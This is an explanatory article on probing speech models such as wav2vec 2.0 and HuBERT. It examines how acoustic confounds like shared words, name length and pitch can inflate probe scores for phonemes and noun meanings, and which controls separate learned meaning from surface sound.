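# Acoustic confounds in probing audio models: separating learned meaning from surface sound

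## What a probe measures, and how sound can raise its score

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activity contains. A researcher runs text or recordings through a trained model, saves the vectors it computes, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as a word's grammatical category or meaning. When the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training data, researchers often conclude that the large model encodes that property. Researchers developed the method mainly on text models and now commonly use it to study speech models.

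In audio, things that share a label often sound alike. For example, "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in meaning and also contain the same spoken word, so a probe for meaning could score well on that pair from the shared sound alone. An acoustic confound is a surface property of the sound that varies with the label and can produce a high score by itself.

### From a recording to a set of vectors

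Much of the evidence comes from two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of the audio. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design they share. A recording enters as 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Seven convolutional blocks, which slide small filters along the signal, shorten it by a factor of 320, leaving one vector about every 20 milliseconds. Each vector is computed from 25 milliseconds of audio. These time steps are called frames.

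The frames then pass through a stack of Transformer layers, and each layer recomputes every frame's vector using all the other frames in the recording. The smaller "base" models have 12 layers, and each frame's vector has 768 numbers. One second of speech gives about 49 vectors at each layer, and a researcher can probe any of them. The vector for a stretch of audio at a given layer is called its representation.

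The two models differ in what they predict. During training, wav2vec 2.0 has about half of its frames hidden and must pick the right vector for each hidden frame from a set that includes 100 wrong ones from the same recording. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sorted frames into 100 clusters by their MFCCs, a standard compact description of the sound spectrum, and trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. They then clustered the vectors from that network's sixth layer and trained a new round on those clusters. Neither procedure uses transcripts or phoneme labels. This makes it interesting when a probe finds linguistic categories in such a model, but it also makes it reasonable to suspect that the probe has found only sound.

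Most labels cover more than one frame. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, put the average phoneme at around 65 milliseconds, or roughly three frames, and a word of 400 milliseconds takes up about 20. To find those frames, researchers use forced alignment, in which software matches a known transcript to the recording and returns start and end times. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, follow the common recipe: feed in a whole stretch of audiobook, cut out the frames inside each phone, syllable or word, and average them,

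h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

The average over "dog" can include information about the neighbouring words, because the Transformer layers have already mixed in the rest of the recording. It also gives every frame the same weight, although *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2024) found that the information that identifies a word is mostly near its centre. Huo and Dunbar probe single frames instead of averaging.

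The choice of labels also affects what a probe's score means. A phone is a speech sound as someone pronounces it, and a phoneme is a class of sounds that distinguishes words in a language. English speakers release a puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not after the *p* in "spin", so the two are different phones. They belong to one phoneme because no pair of English words differs only in that puff. Datasets often give such variants the same label. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), a study of speech recognition models, does this by using the 39 categories of a pronouncing dictionary. A probe trained on merged labels can learn the merger from the labels, so its score does not show that the network groups the two kinds of *p*.

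### Training and testing the probe

The large model stays frozen throughout, and only the probe's own numbers change. The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write as

predicted label ~ softmax(Ah + b).

Here h is the representation, A is a table of weights with one row per category, b holds one offset per category, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For 39 phonemes and 768 numbers per frame, the probe has 39 × 768 + 39 = 29,991 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher then measures accuracy on test data not used in training.

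A probe's score depends heavily on the test data. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) labelled the pitch of each frame as high or low for its speaker, and kept 6 of 20 speakers for testing. A probe trained on those 6 voices could have memorised the dividing line between high and low for each speaker.

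A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has one or more extra layers, so it can combine features in ways that a linear probe cannot. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A companion essay, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares such a representation to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a network can classify its photos. Linear probes reduce this problem, but they measure only what a simple readout can extract, which *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* calls linear accessibility. They can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

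Some properties are relations between items, such as the number of steps between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree. Researchers test for these with a structural probe, which learns a linear projection B so that the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between the projected representations of items i and j approximates the known distance between the items.

### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a probe identifies the correct phoneme 85 percent of the time. A reader could take that accuracy as evidence that the representation contains phoneme information, that the network learned this information in training, and that the information is abstracted from the sound.

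The easiest claim to establish, and the least surprising, is that the network's vectors contain information about the label. The network computes them from the audio, so they cannot contain anything about the label that the audio lacked. A good score shows only that a probe of this type can extract the information, not how prominent it is. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered speaker identity from wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5 percent accuracy and phone labels with 70.3 percent, but they warn that these results do not definitively show which of the two matters more to the representation.

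Showing that a model learned a property requires comparing its probe score with the score from the same network before training, or soon after training starts. Tanibata and colleagues probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at many points in training and scored the probes by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. After only 100 steps, the best layers already scored 0.65 to 0.68 at finding the boundaries between phones, and full training raised those scores only to 0.76 and 0.79. Scores for phoneme identity rose from about 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. Probes on the fully trained models detect both properties, but training contributed far more to phoneme identity.

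Even that rise does not establish that the network has learned abstract meaning, since a network can also learn to describe sound in finer detail. An abstract representation of a word's meaning should be close to the representation of a synonym that sounds different, and far from that of a similar-sounding word with another meaning. Most disputes about audio probes concern whether a network has learned such abstract representations.

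Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe shows a correlation between a representation and a property, and that the model may not use the property in its predictions. The controls described below do not test whether it does.

### How a confound gets in

Two routes can lead from a recording to the same correct answer:

- abstract route: recording → linguistic category → representation → probe → correct label
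- acoustic route: recording → surface feature of the sound → representation → probe → correct label

A probe can predict a label from surface sound whenever an acoustic feature correlates with that label in the dataset. The score is the same whether the probe uses sound or meaning, because its training rewards any feature that predicts the label.

Shen and colleagues give an example that also applies to text, in which a probe predicts grammatical category with 85 percent accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may be identifying the word and getting the category as a by-product. In speech, the sound identifies the word, so a probe could predict grammatical category well even if the network represented only how words sound.

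### The controls, and the claim each one tests

Chance is the score from guessing, which usually means always giving the most common label. Comparing a probe's score with chance helps show whether the model's representations contain the information being probed for. If the score is no better than chance, the probe has found no such information, at least none that a probe of its type can extract.

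An untrained baseline is the same network with random weights, probed in the same way. Comparing the trained network with it tests whether learning raised the probe's score. This baseline is more demanding than chance because, as Belinkov notes, a probe can decode a good deal even from random features.

A control model with the same design but different training audio can test the narrower question of whether the training had to include speech, or speech in the language under study. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) compared English-trained models with models trained on French, music and environmental sounds. If the music model scores as well as the English one, training on English contributed little to the score. If it scores worse, exposure to speech made a difference, though perhaps only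 by helping the network represent speech sounds more precisely. Control audio may also include some speech, which made up an estimated 8 percent of the environmental-sound data.

The remaining controls address abstraction. An acoustic-feature baseline is a probe trained directly on simple descriptions of the sound, such as a spectrogram or measurements of pitch and loudness. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) uses this baseline for emotion. A high baseline score shows that the label is easy to predict from surface sound. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may have recombined the same acoustic details into a form that suits a linear probe.

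To compare the effects of sound and meaning, a researcher can take one pair of words that sound alike and another pair that mean nearly the same, then measure which pair lies closer together in the representation. Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, give the examples of "dog" and "dig" for sound, and "dog" and "puppy" for meaning.

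A held-out word split keeps every word form in the test set out of the training set, so the probe cannot succeed by recognising a word from training. It can still use sounds that different words share. English words ending in "-ness" are nearly all nouns, and a probe that has learned this pattern from "kindness" will classify "darkness" correctly without an abstract representation of nouns.

Residualisation removes measured features from the representation before probing. The researcher fits a regression that predicts the representation h from the features z, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on what is left:

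r = h − Wz.

A sharp drop in the score after removal means the probe depended on those features or on something that varies with them. If the score stays high, those features don't fully explain it. Huo and Dunbar used phoneme labels as z to test whether speech models represent words as anything more than strings of phonemes. In HuBERT's ninth layer, the removal cut a phoneme probe's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.28. Word recognition was much less affected and still peaked in the later layers.

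The remaining phoneme accuracy of 28 percent is well above the 11.6 percent share of the most common phoneme, so some phoneme information remained. Huo and Dunbar traced this largely to their decision to exclude from the regression any frame whose phoneme was a whole word. With those frames included, phoneme accuracy fell below 16 percent in layers 1 to 10. The method can also remove more than intended. It removes only what was measured, in the form that the regression can capture, so subtracting phoneme labels does not control for a speaker's loudness.

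### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang were worried about the probe itself. A powerful probe might simply memorise which label goes with which word, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe more than the representation. To measure this they invented control tasks. Every word type, meaning the word as a dictionary entry and not a single occurrence of it, gets a label at random, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label. No representation can have encoded such an arbitrary assignment in advance, so a probe can succeed only by identifying words and memorising their labels. The measure they derive is

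selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

They tested probes for part of speech, with 45 possible tags, on the text model ELMo. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP was about as accurate on the real tags, at 97.3 percent, but it reached 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

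To see how the measure behaves with speech, suppose a researcher has recordings of 5,000 different words, and half of the recordings are nouns and half are verbs. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin once for each word to label it a noun or a verb. If "dog" comes up as a verb, every recording of "dog" counts as a verb, whoever is speaking. The researcher trains each probe once on the real labels and once on the coin-toss labels, and tests it on 1,000 recordings.

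| Probe | Correct on real labels | Correct on coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 900 (90%) | 650 (65%) | 25 points |
| MLP | 910 (91%) | 870 (87%) | 4 points |
| Pitch threshold only | 800 (80%) | 500 (50%) | 30 points |

If 90 percent of the test recordings are of words that also occur in training, the best possible control score is 95 percent, because a probe can get all of the familiar words right and half of the rest by luck. The linear probe memorises much less than the MLP, which comes close to that ceiling. The MLP's 91 percent on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about the representation.

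The last row shows a problem with selectivity, because its probe scores highest of the three without using any grammar. Suppose that nouns in this corpus tend to come at the ends of sentences, where the speaker's voice drops. A probe that simply labels low-pitched words as nouns gets 80 percent of the real labels right. It gets only about 50 percent of the coin-toss labels right, because those labels are unrelated to pitch.

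The random labels in a control task break the link between label and pitch as well as the link between label and meaning. Subtracting the control score therefore removes credit for memorising individual words, but not for using an acoustic cue that many nouns share. A probe can thus achieve high selectivity by using pitch to identify nouns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, is too generous for audio when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

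High selectivity is still some evidence against acoustic explanations. A speech probe memorises a word's label by attaching it to the word's sound, and a low control score shows that the probe does this poorly. Its score on the real task is therefore less likely to come from memorising the sounds of many familiar words.

Control tasks have other limits. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks do not resemble natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task must give it the same label every time. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond word-level properties. If a researcher probing for phonemes assigns each one a random label, the control task mostly renames the categories, so a probe that can tell phonemes apart will do about as well on the new labels as on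 the original ones.

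## Noun meanings in speech models, and compounds such as "hunting dog"

Orhan and colleagues tested whether speech models, which train on sound alone, learn anything about what English nouns mean. They turned tens of thousands of nouns into synthetic speech, ran the recordings through wav2vec 2.0 models, and compared distances between the resulting representations with distances in WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English words by meaning. At most sizes, models trained on English speech scored highest. But models trained on music and environmental sounds, which had little or no opportunity to learn English, also scored above zero. One possible reason is that nouns close together in WordNet often share a spoken word, as "dog" and "hunting dog" do.

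### The nouns and the train/test split

Each WordNet entry, or synset, represents one sense and lists the words and phrases for it. Each noun sense links to a more general one, so "dog" leads up through "mammal" and "animal" to "entity" at the top. The distance between two nouns is the number of links on the shortest path between them.

Many nouns have several senses ("time" alone belongs to 15 synsets), so Orhan and colleagues had to choose one name for each sense. They preferred names that no other synset shared, removed 9,593 very narrow senses of ambiguous words, and chose among the remaining names by word frequency. They also dropped nouns that do not occur in LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus used to train the English models. This left 35,352 nouns.

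The preference for unambiguous names probably increased the number of compounds. For example, the procedure would select "Spanish pointer" over "pointer" as the name of a dog breed, because "pointer" can also mean an arrow on a screen.

To test the probe on every part of the hierarchy, Orhan and colleagues defined a category as a synset plus everything below it, and tried to put a fifth of each category in the test set. Categories sit inside one another, so no simple rule produces such a split. They searched for one by simulated annealing, which makes small random changes, keeps those that help, and accepts harmful ones less and less often. The search tried to minimise

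cost = Σⱼ (tⱼ − 0.2 |Cⱼ|)²,

where |Cⱼ| is the number of nouns in category j and tⱼ is how many of them are in the test set.

The result is a fair test of coverage, but it is not a held-out word split. About four fifths of the names for kinds of dog are in the training set, and many of them may contain the spoken word "dog". So even if "hunting dog" appears only in the test set, the probe may already have been trained on the sound of "dog".

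### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019) designed the structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to look for grammatical trees in text models. The probe learns a projection B, which for the nouns has to make ‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖² match dᵢⱼ, the number of WordNet links between nouns i and j.

In the original version, training minimises the average absolute difference between the two distances over all pairs of words in a sentence. Orhan and colleagues instead present nouns in sets of 12. Their matrix B projects each representation onto 200 dimensions, so for a representation of 768 numbers, the probe has 153,600 trainable parameters.

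Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice. One explanation is geometric. If every link in a tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, points separated by two links are √2 apart, and points separated by three are √3 apart. Squaring these distances gives 2 and 3, the number of links.

A linear probe of this kind is fairly restrictive, but it can still find structure in a network that has learned little. On English newspaper text, the correlation between predicted and true grammatical distances was 0.83 for a layer of ELMo and up to 0.87 for the larger BERT model. When Hewitt and Manning put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, the correlation was 0.73. Assuming that each word attaches to the next one gave 0.58.

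For the nouns, the score is the correlation between predicted and true distances in the test set, taken from the layer where it is highest. The noun study's methods section calls this a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, but its results table labels it Pearson, which compares the values themselves.

### The models

The music and environmental-sound models come from an earlier study by Orhan, Boubenec and King, *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* (2025). They trained separate wav2vec 2.0 models on 951 hours of LibriSpeech, 588 hours of music from the Free Music Archive, and 622 hours of environmental sounds from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips. They used AudioSet's labels to filter out speech and music, but estimated that errors left about 56 hours of speech and 37 hours of music.

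A control model is only informative if its training worked. Orhan, Boubenec and King checked this by having their models classify nonsense syllables, musical genres and environmental scenes, and found that each model did best on the kind of audio it had trained on.

These models come in two sizes, one with 94 million parameters and 12 Transformer layers, the other with 30 million parameters and three layers. At 315 million parameters, the noun study has only two speech models, one English and one French, and no music or environmental-sound model. The French model belongs to the LeBenchmark family. *What Has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was trained on 7,000 hours of speech, more than seven times the size of LibriSpeech.

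Orhan and colleagues also probed text models, ranging from the small Pythia models to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

### How a shared word can imitate a tree of meanings

Take a simplified hierarchy in which "dog" and "spider" hang directly under "animal", "hunting dog" hangs under "dog", and "wolf spider" hangs under "spider". Now represent each name by a vector that only marks which words occur in it. With the coordinates in the order dog, spider, hunting, wolf, the vectors are

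- dog = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- spider = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- hunting dog = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- wolf spider = (0, 1, 0, 1)

These vectors contain no information about what a dog or a spider is, but their squared distances match the tree exactly without training B. The match disappears if we rename the hunting dog "beagle" and the wolf spider "tarantula", so that each name is a single word with its own coordinate.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance with compounds | Squared distance with unrelated names |
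|---|---|---|---|
| dog, hunting dog | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| spider, wolf spider | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| dog, spider | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dog, wolf spider | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| hunting dog, spider | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| hunting dog, wolf spider | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Training could not make the second version work on new nouns. A probe can memorise where "beagle" belongs, but training never adjusted the coordinate for a noun outside the training set. With compounds, what the probe learned about the "dog" coordinate applies to every new name that contains "dog".

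Only the first two pairs in the table share a word. The other four match the tree because of the length of their names. When two names share no words, their squared distance is the total number of words in both, and the longer names are lower in this tree. If names lower in WordNet also tend to be longer, a probe could use the same cue in real recordings, because longer names take longer to say.

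The exact match depends on treating a speech model's representation as a list of words, which is a simplification. Researchers often average a representation over time. If "hunting dog" is the average of its two word vectors instead of their sum, the correlation with the tree before training falls from 1 to 0.45. A matrix B that doubles the "hunting" and "wolf" coordinates raises it to 0.97.

Word overlap is also a useful cue in real hierarchies. *INRIASAC* (2015) describes a system for finding the more general term for a given term. One of its rules checks whether one term ends with the other, as "communications satellite" ends with "satellite". A related rule, which checks the start of a term, was unexpectedly productive for chemical names. *Every child should have parents* (2019) reports that the winning system in a 2016 competition to build such hierarchies automatically combined overlap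 between terms with patterns from text.

These rules work because the main word of an English compound usually names the category. *Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (2018) gives the examples "houseboat" and "speedboat", both kinds of boat. The shared sound is therefore a clue to meaning, but a network can represent the sound "boat" in both words without representing anything else about boats.

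### The scores

The table shows the correlations that Orhan and colleagues report for the speech and control models.

| Training audio | 30M parameters | 94M parameters | 315M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 0.044 | 0.065 | not tested |
| Music | 0.080 | 0.070 | not tested |
| French speech | not tested | not tested | 0.126 |
| English speech | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.147 |

All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.104 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in WordNet distances. Correlations for the Pythia text models range from 0.118 at 70 million parameters to 0.29 at 1.4 billion, and those for the Llama 2 models reach about 0.42.

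The text scores are not a pure measure of meaning either, because the written form of "hunting dog" also contains "dog". The smallest Pythia model, which trained on English text, scores below a speech model that trained on French. The French model is larger, but its score is still hard to explain if the probe measures only knowledge of English nouns.

The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation. At 94 million parameters, the music model, a control, has a correlation of 0.070 and the English model has 0.104, so the music model explains 45 percent as much variation as the English model. Dividing the two correlations gives 67 percent, but that figure can't be read as the acoustic share because correlations are not additive.

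Or suppose that the English model combines the music model's cue with an uncorrelated cue from meaning. The meaning cue alone would then have a correlation of √(0.104² − 0.070²), or about 0.077, slightly more than the sound cue's 0.070. The same two scores are therefore consistent with sound contributing either more or less than meaning.

I don't think a better formula would help much, because the music model's score does not measure how much the English model gets from sound.

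Training on English makes a network better at representing English speech, so the English model probably recognises the "dog" in "hunting dog" more reliably than the music model does. This difference could account for the whole gap of 0.034 between the two models.

The control models also differ from each other by as much as they differ from the English model. At 30 million parameters, the English model has no lead over the music model, and the music model beats the environmental-sound model by 0.036. Neither control model is likely to have learned what English nouns mean, so a gap of this size can evidently arise without any difference in knowledge of meaning.

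Training time may matter too. Orhan and colleagues list English models with 94 million parameters trained for either 100,000 or 400,000 steps, but both controls trained for only 100,000. The table of scores does not show which English model scored 0.104.

### Evidence for some learned meaning

The effect of network size still suggests that English training adds something relevant. The English score rises with size, from 0.080 to 0.104 to 0.147, while the music score falls from 0.080 to 0.070. If the probe used only a crude feature of the recordings, such as their length, it is unclear why larger networks would help with English but not with music.

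Orhan and colleagues also tested categories directly, classifying each noun from the five nouns with the nearest representations and scoring the result by F1. Among the 187 categories with more than 100 nouns, the English model did better than the environmental-sound model in 167, or 89 percent. Its average F1 lead grew through the network and peaked at about 0.1 in layer 10.

This advantage is more consistent than the small correlations suggest, but it has some weaknesses as evidence of meaning. The comparison uses the weaker of the two controls. The categories also overlap, since every mammal is an animal, so the 167 wins are not independent. Finally, a nearest-neighbour test is especially sensitive to shared words. If the five nearest neighbours of "hunting dog" are other names ending in "dog", the test will classify it correctly, and a model that represents English words more clearly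 will find more such neighbours.

A second probe gave similar results. Orhan and colleagues worried that it was too strict to require exact distances, since the distance between "dog" and "river" hardly needs to be as precise as the one between "dog" and "cat". They therefore trained a contrastive probe, which only tries to place directly linked nouns closer together than unlinked ones. For noun i, it minimises

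−log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖(hᵢ − hₖ)B‖²) ],

where j runs over the nouns linked to i and k over the nouns not linked to it. To score the probe, they sorted all other nouns by their distance from each noun and checked how high its true neighbours ranked. The English-trained models did better on this measure than the models trained on music, environmental sounds or French.

The result shows that the English advantage does not depend on one choice of probe. It is less useful for separating meaning from sound, because the contrastive probe learns to bring together directly linked pairs such as "dog" and "hunting dog".

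The order in which categories emerged during training is harder to interpret. Earlier theoretical work on simple networks predicts that broad categories form before narrow ones. Orhan and colleagues did not find this order in wav2vec 2.0, where primates and rodents did not separate before dogs and cats did. One might expect this result if the network were picking up shared words, which tend to mark narrow categories, but the theory may also not apply to networks of this kind.

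Sentence tests also suggest that speech models encode meaning only weakly. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (2025) used linear probes on 16 models to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate on grammatical contrasts than on conceptual ones, where accuracy peaked at around 65 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent if the two answers were equally common.

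The noun results are compatible with a small amount of learned meaning, but also with a model that recognises English words well and has learned nothing about what they refer to. Huo and Dunbar warn that word probes in general can succeed just by identifying the word from its sound. Testing on new nouns prevents this for "beagle", but not for "hunting dog".

### One voice, shared suffixes and cognates

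A single speech synthesiser produced each noun in isolation, using its default English voice, so differences between speakers and neighbouring words in a sentence cannot affect the score. But using one synthetic voice probably also makes "dog" sound more alike in "dog" and "hunting dog" than it would in recordings of different people, which makes the acoustic shortcut easier.

Testing the models on isolated words could also underestimate what they have learned. Orhan, Boubenec and King trained their models on clips of 2 to 20 seconds, and a single noun usually lasts less than a second. An isolated noun also lacks the context that a model might use to represent its meaning.

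Nouns can also share sounds because they have the same suffix. "Arthritis" and "bronchitis" both end in "-itis", which means inflammation, and WordNet places such diseases near each other. A probe that relies on this ending is using sound, but the sound carries meaning, and a human listener who had never heard "bronchitis" might use the same clue. Removing every pair with a shared suffix would therefore remove some of the knowledge the experiment is meant to find.

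Speech models can relate word forms by more than their endings. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) found a consistent linear relationship between the representations of English nouns and verbs and those of their regular inflected forms, such as plurals. This relationship did not directly follow the units of sound or word structure that linguists use. However, they studied models optimised for word recognition, and inflections change a noun's meaning much less than a suffix such as "-itis" does.

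Cognates complicate the French comparison. English and French share many nouns, such as "animal" and "distance", with similar pronunciations. If the French model learned something about the meaning of these words, some of that knowledge might transfer to the English recordings, and the English model's lead of 0.021 would understate the contribution of meaning. The French model's much larger training set could also have narrowed the gap. For both reasons, the French model's score of 0.126 is not a reliable estimate of what a speech model can achieve from sound alone.

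### Testing without shared words

Orhan and colleagues did not repeat the analysis without pairs that share a word. Doing so would be the most direct test of the "hunting dog" explanation, but just dropping those pairs from the test score would not be enough. In the toy example, dropping them would leave the distances 2, 3, 3 and 4, which still match the tree perfectly because of the length of the names.

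Dropping them might also have little effect on the overall correlation. The 35,352 nouns form about 625 million pairs. If 50 of the names contained "dog", they would form only 1,225 pairs with each other. Shared words could therefore strongly affect which nouns are nearest neighbours but have little effect on a correlation over all distances. Name length may be a more serious confound for the main score.

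A stronger test would use only single-word nouns, exclude closed compounds such as "houseboat", and compare nouns of similar duration. If the English model still outperformed the music model, shared words and length could not explain the difference. If it did not, better word recognition would be the more likely explanation for the original result.

It would also take little compute to train the same probe on vectors that only mark which words occur in each name, as in the toy example. The probe's score on the real WordNet nouns would show how much of the hierarchy can be recovered from word overlap and name length alone.

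Misleading compound names offer another check. A prairie dog is a rodent, so "prairie dog" should be near "squirrel" in a representation based on meaning, but near "dog" in one based on the shared word.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues came somewhat closer to separating the two explanations in Dutch, using natural recordings of one audiobook reader. They selected 60 nouns and 20 each of verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They then compared the distances between the spoken words in each model's representations with the distances between word vectors from fastText, a model trained on written text. They analysed each part of speech separately and excluded pairs of recordings of the same word. Models trained on 831 hours of Dutch speech matched the fastText distances better than the environmental-sound model from Orhan's group did.

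An earlier study, *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), excluded same-word pairs too, and took its recordings of each word from different speakers.

This exclusion prevents two recordings of "hond", the Dutch word for dog, from raising the score just because they sound alike. It would still allow a pair such as "hond" and "jachthond" (hunting dog), because they count as different words. FastText also builds its vectors partly from letter sequences, so words with similar spellings can have similar vectors even when their meanings differ. De Heer Kloots and colleagues acknowledge that their semantic scores may therefore partly reflect word form.

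## Phonemes found in untrained networks and in models of non-speech sound

In the noun experiment, models trained on music and environmental sounds scored above zero even though they had little chance to learn English. The problem is worse for phonemes, because a phoneme label depends much more directly on sound than a word's meaning does. A network that represents sound in enough detail should help a probe tell "s" from "m" even if its training included no speech. Researchers have measured this effect by probing networks with random weights and networks trained on animal calls, rain and traffic.

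### Probing random weights

*Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) examined a network trained to match pictures with spoken descriptions. A linear classifier could identify phonemes from every layer, and did best on the lower recurrent ones. Neither this study nor similar ones up to 2019 reported a score for the same network with random weights, so readers could not tell how much training had contributed to these results.

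Two of its authors later ran that comparison. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) probed trained and random versions of three networks. One was a Transformer that transcribed LibriSpeech recordings. The other two were recurrent networks, which process a recording frame by frame and carry their internal state forward. One of these matched photographs with spoken captions, and the other transcribed the same captions. Most researchers now use self-supervised models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison exposed a problem that still affects newer work.

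They used two methods, a linear probe and representational similarity analysis (RSA). The probe's score was the fraction by which it reduced error compared with always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is wrong 90 percent of the time and the probe is wrong 45 percent of the time, the score is 0.5. RSA, which usually involves no training, measures how similar the network's vectors are for each pair of items and correlates those similarities with the ones expected from linguistics.

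Chrupała and colleagues applied both methods to single frames and to whole utterances. For single frames, the probe named the phoneme, and RSA checked whether frames of the same phoneme had similar vectors. For whole utterances, they combined all the frames into one vector, in the simplest case by averaging. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance, and RSA compared the vectors with the similarity of the phoneme transcriptions,

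similarity(a, b) = 1 − edit distance(a, b) / length of the longer transcription.

The edit distance is the smallest number of phoneme insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one transcription into the other. "Dog" and "dig" differ in one phoneme out of three, so their similarity is 0.67.

The table summarises how clearly each method separated trained networks from random ones.

| Method | Single frames | Whole utterances |
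|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | clearly for the Transformer, only slightly for the recurrent networks | clearly |
| RSA | poorly, with low scores throughout | clearly |

Most scores for random networks were well above zero, and some were close to those of the trained networks. If Chrupała and colleagues had used only the single-frame probe, they would have concluded that training had little effect on how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

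One possible explanation for the high random scores is that a recurrent layer with random weights still mixes the current frame's features with one another and with the layer's own state from the previous frame. Both kinds of mixing can make phonemes easier for a linear probe to identify, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. Engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a simple model on its output. A random Transformer layer instead mixes each frame with all the others in the recording, which tends to obscure local detail. The random Transformer's phoneme scores stayed flat across layers.

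Chrupała and colleagues recommend always testing a random network and using whole-utterance measures alongside the single-frame probe. Whole-utterance results need careful interpretation, because averaging over an utterance pushes the vectors of a random recurrent network towards zero and leaves them almost uninformative. The wide gap between trained and random networks at this scale therefore comes partly from the averaging, and does not show that training added much phoneme information to individual frames.

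The picture-matching network had a confound of its own. Captions for similar photographs tend to use similar words, so a layer that encoded only what was in the picture could still match the phoneme transcriptions. To check this, Chrupała and colleagues predicted transcription similarity from picture similarity alone, then added the similarity of the network's vectors and measured the further drop in error:

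partial R² = (error with pictures only − error with pictures and vectors) / error with pictures only.

In the top recurrent layers, the vectors still improved the prediction substantially. The same calculation would work for an acoustic confound, using the similarity of two spectrograms instead of two pictures.

### Distances between vowels

The phoneme test by Orhan and colleagues requires a probe to recover how much vowels differ, not just to label them. They described each English vowel by its articulatory features, such as tongue height, and defined the distance between two vowels as the number of features on which they differ, from 0 to 12. They then trained a structural probe to reproduce these distances from wav2vec 2.0's representations of synthetic speech, generated from the 16,622 sentences of an English web corpus.

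The English model with 94 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.75 with the true distances, compared with 0.2 before training. The best layers were between half and four fifths of the way up the network. Larger English models did better than smaller ones, and models trained on French, music or environmental sounds did worse than English models overall. The untrained network was a Transformer, so its low score fits what Chrupała and colleagues found for random Transformers.

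Training time is unlikely to explain the gap. The vowel structure emerged in the English model after about 90,000 training steps, and the music and environmental-sound models trained for 100,000. By then the English model had processed roughly a billion spoken words, counting repetitions, about a hundred times what a child hears in the first year.

In one exception to the ranking by training audio, the French models with 94 and 315 million parameters outperformed the smallest English model, which has only three Transformer layers. Orhan and colleagues consider this unsurprising given the small model's limited capacity. It means that a model's score can't be used to measure its exposure to English, and that comparisons are fair only between models of the same size.

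Orhan and colleagues conclude that the controls prove the vowel structure results from "speech-specific processes". This goes further than their results, since they count the French models among those that performed poorly, and French is also speech. The pattern fits English-specific learning at least as well. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a network represents sounds most precisely when they resemble its training audio.

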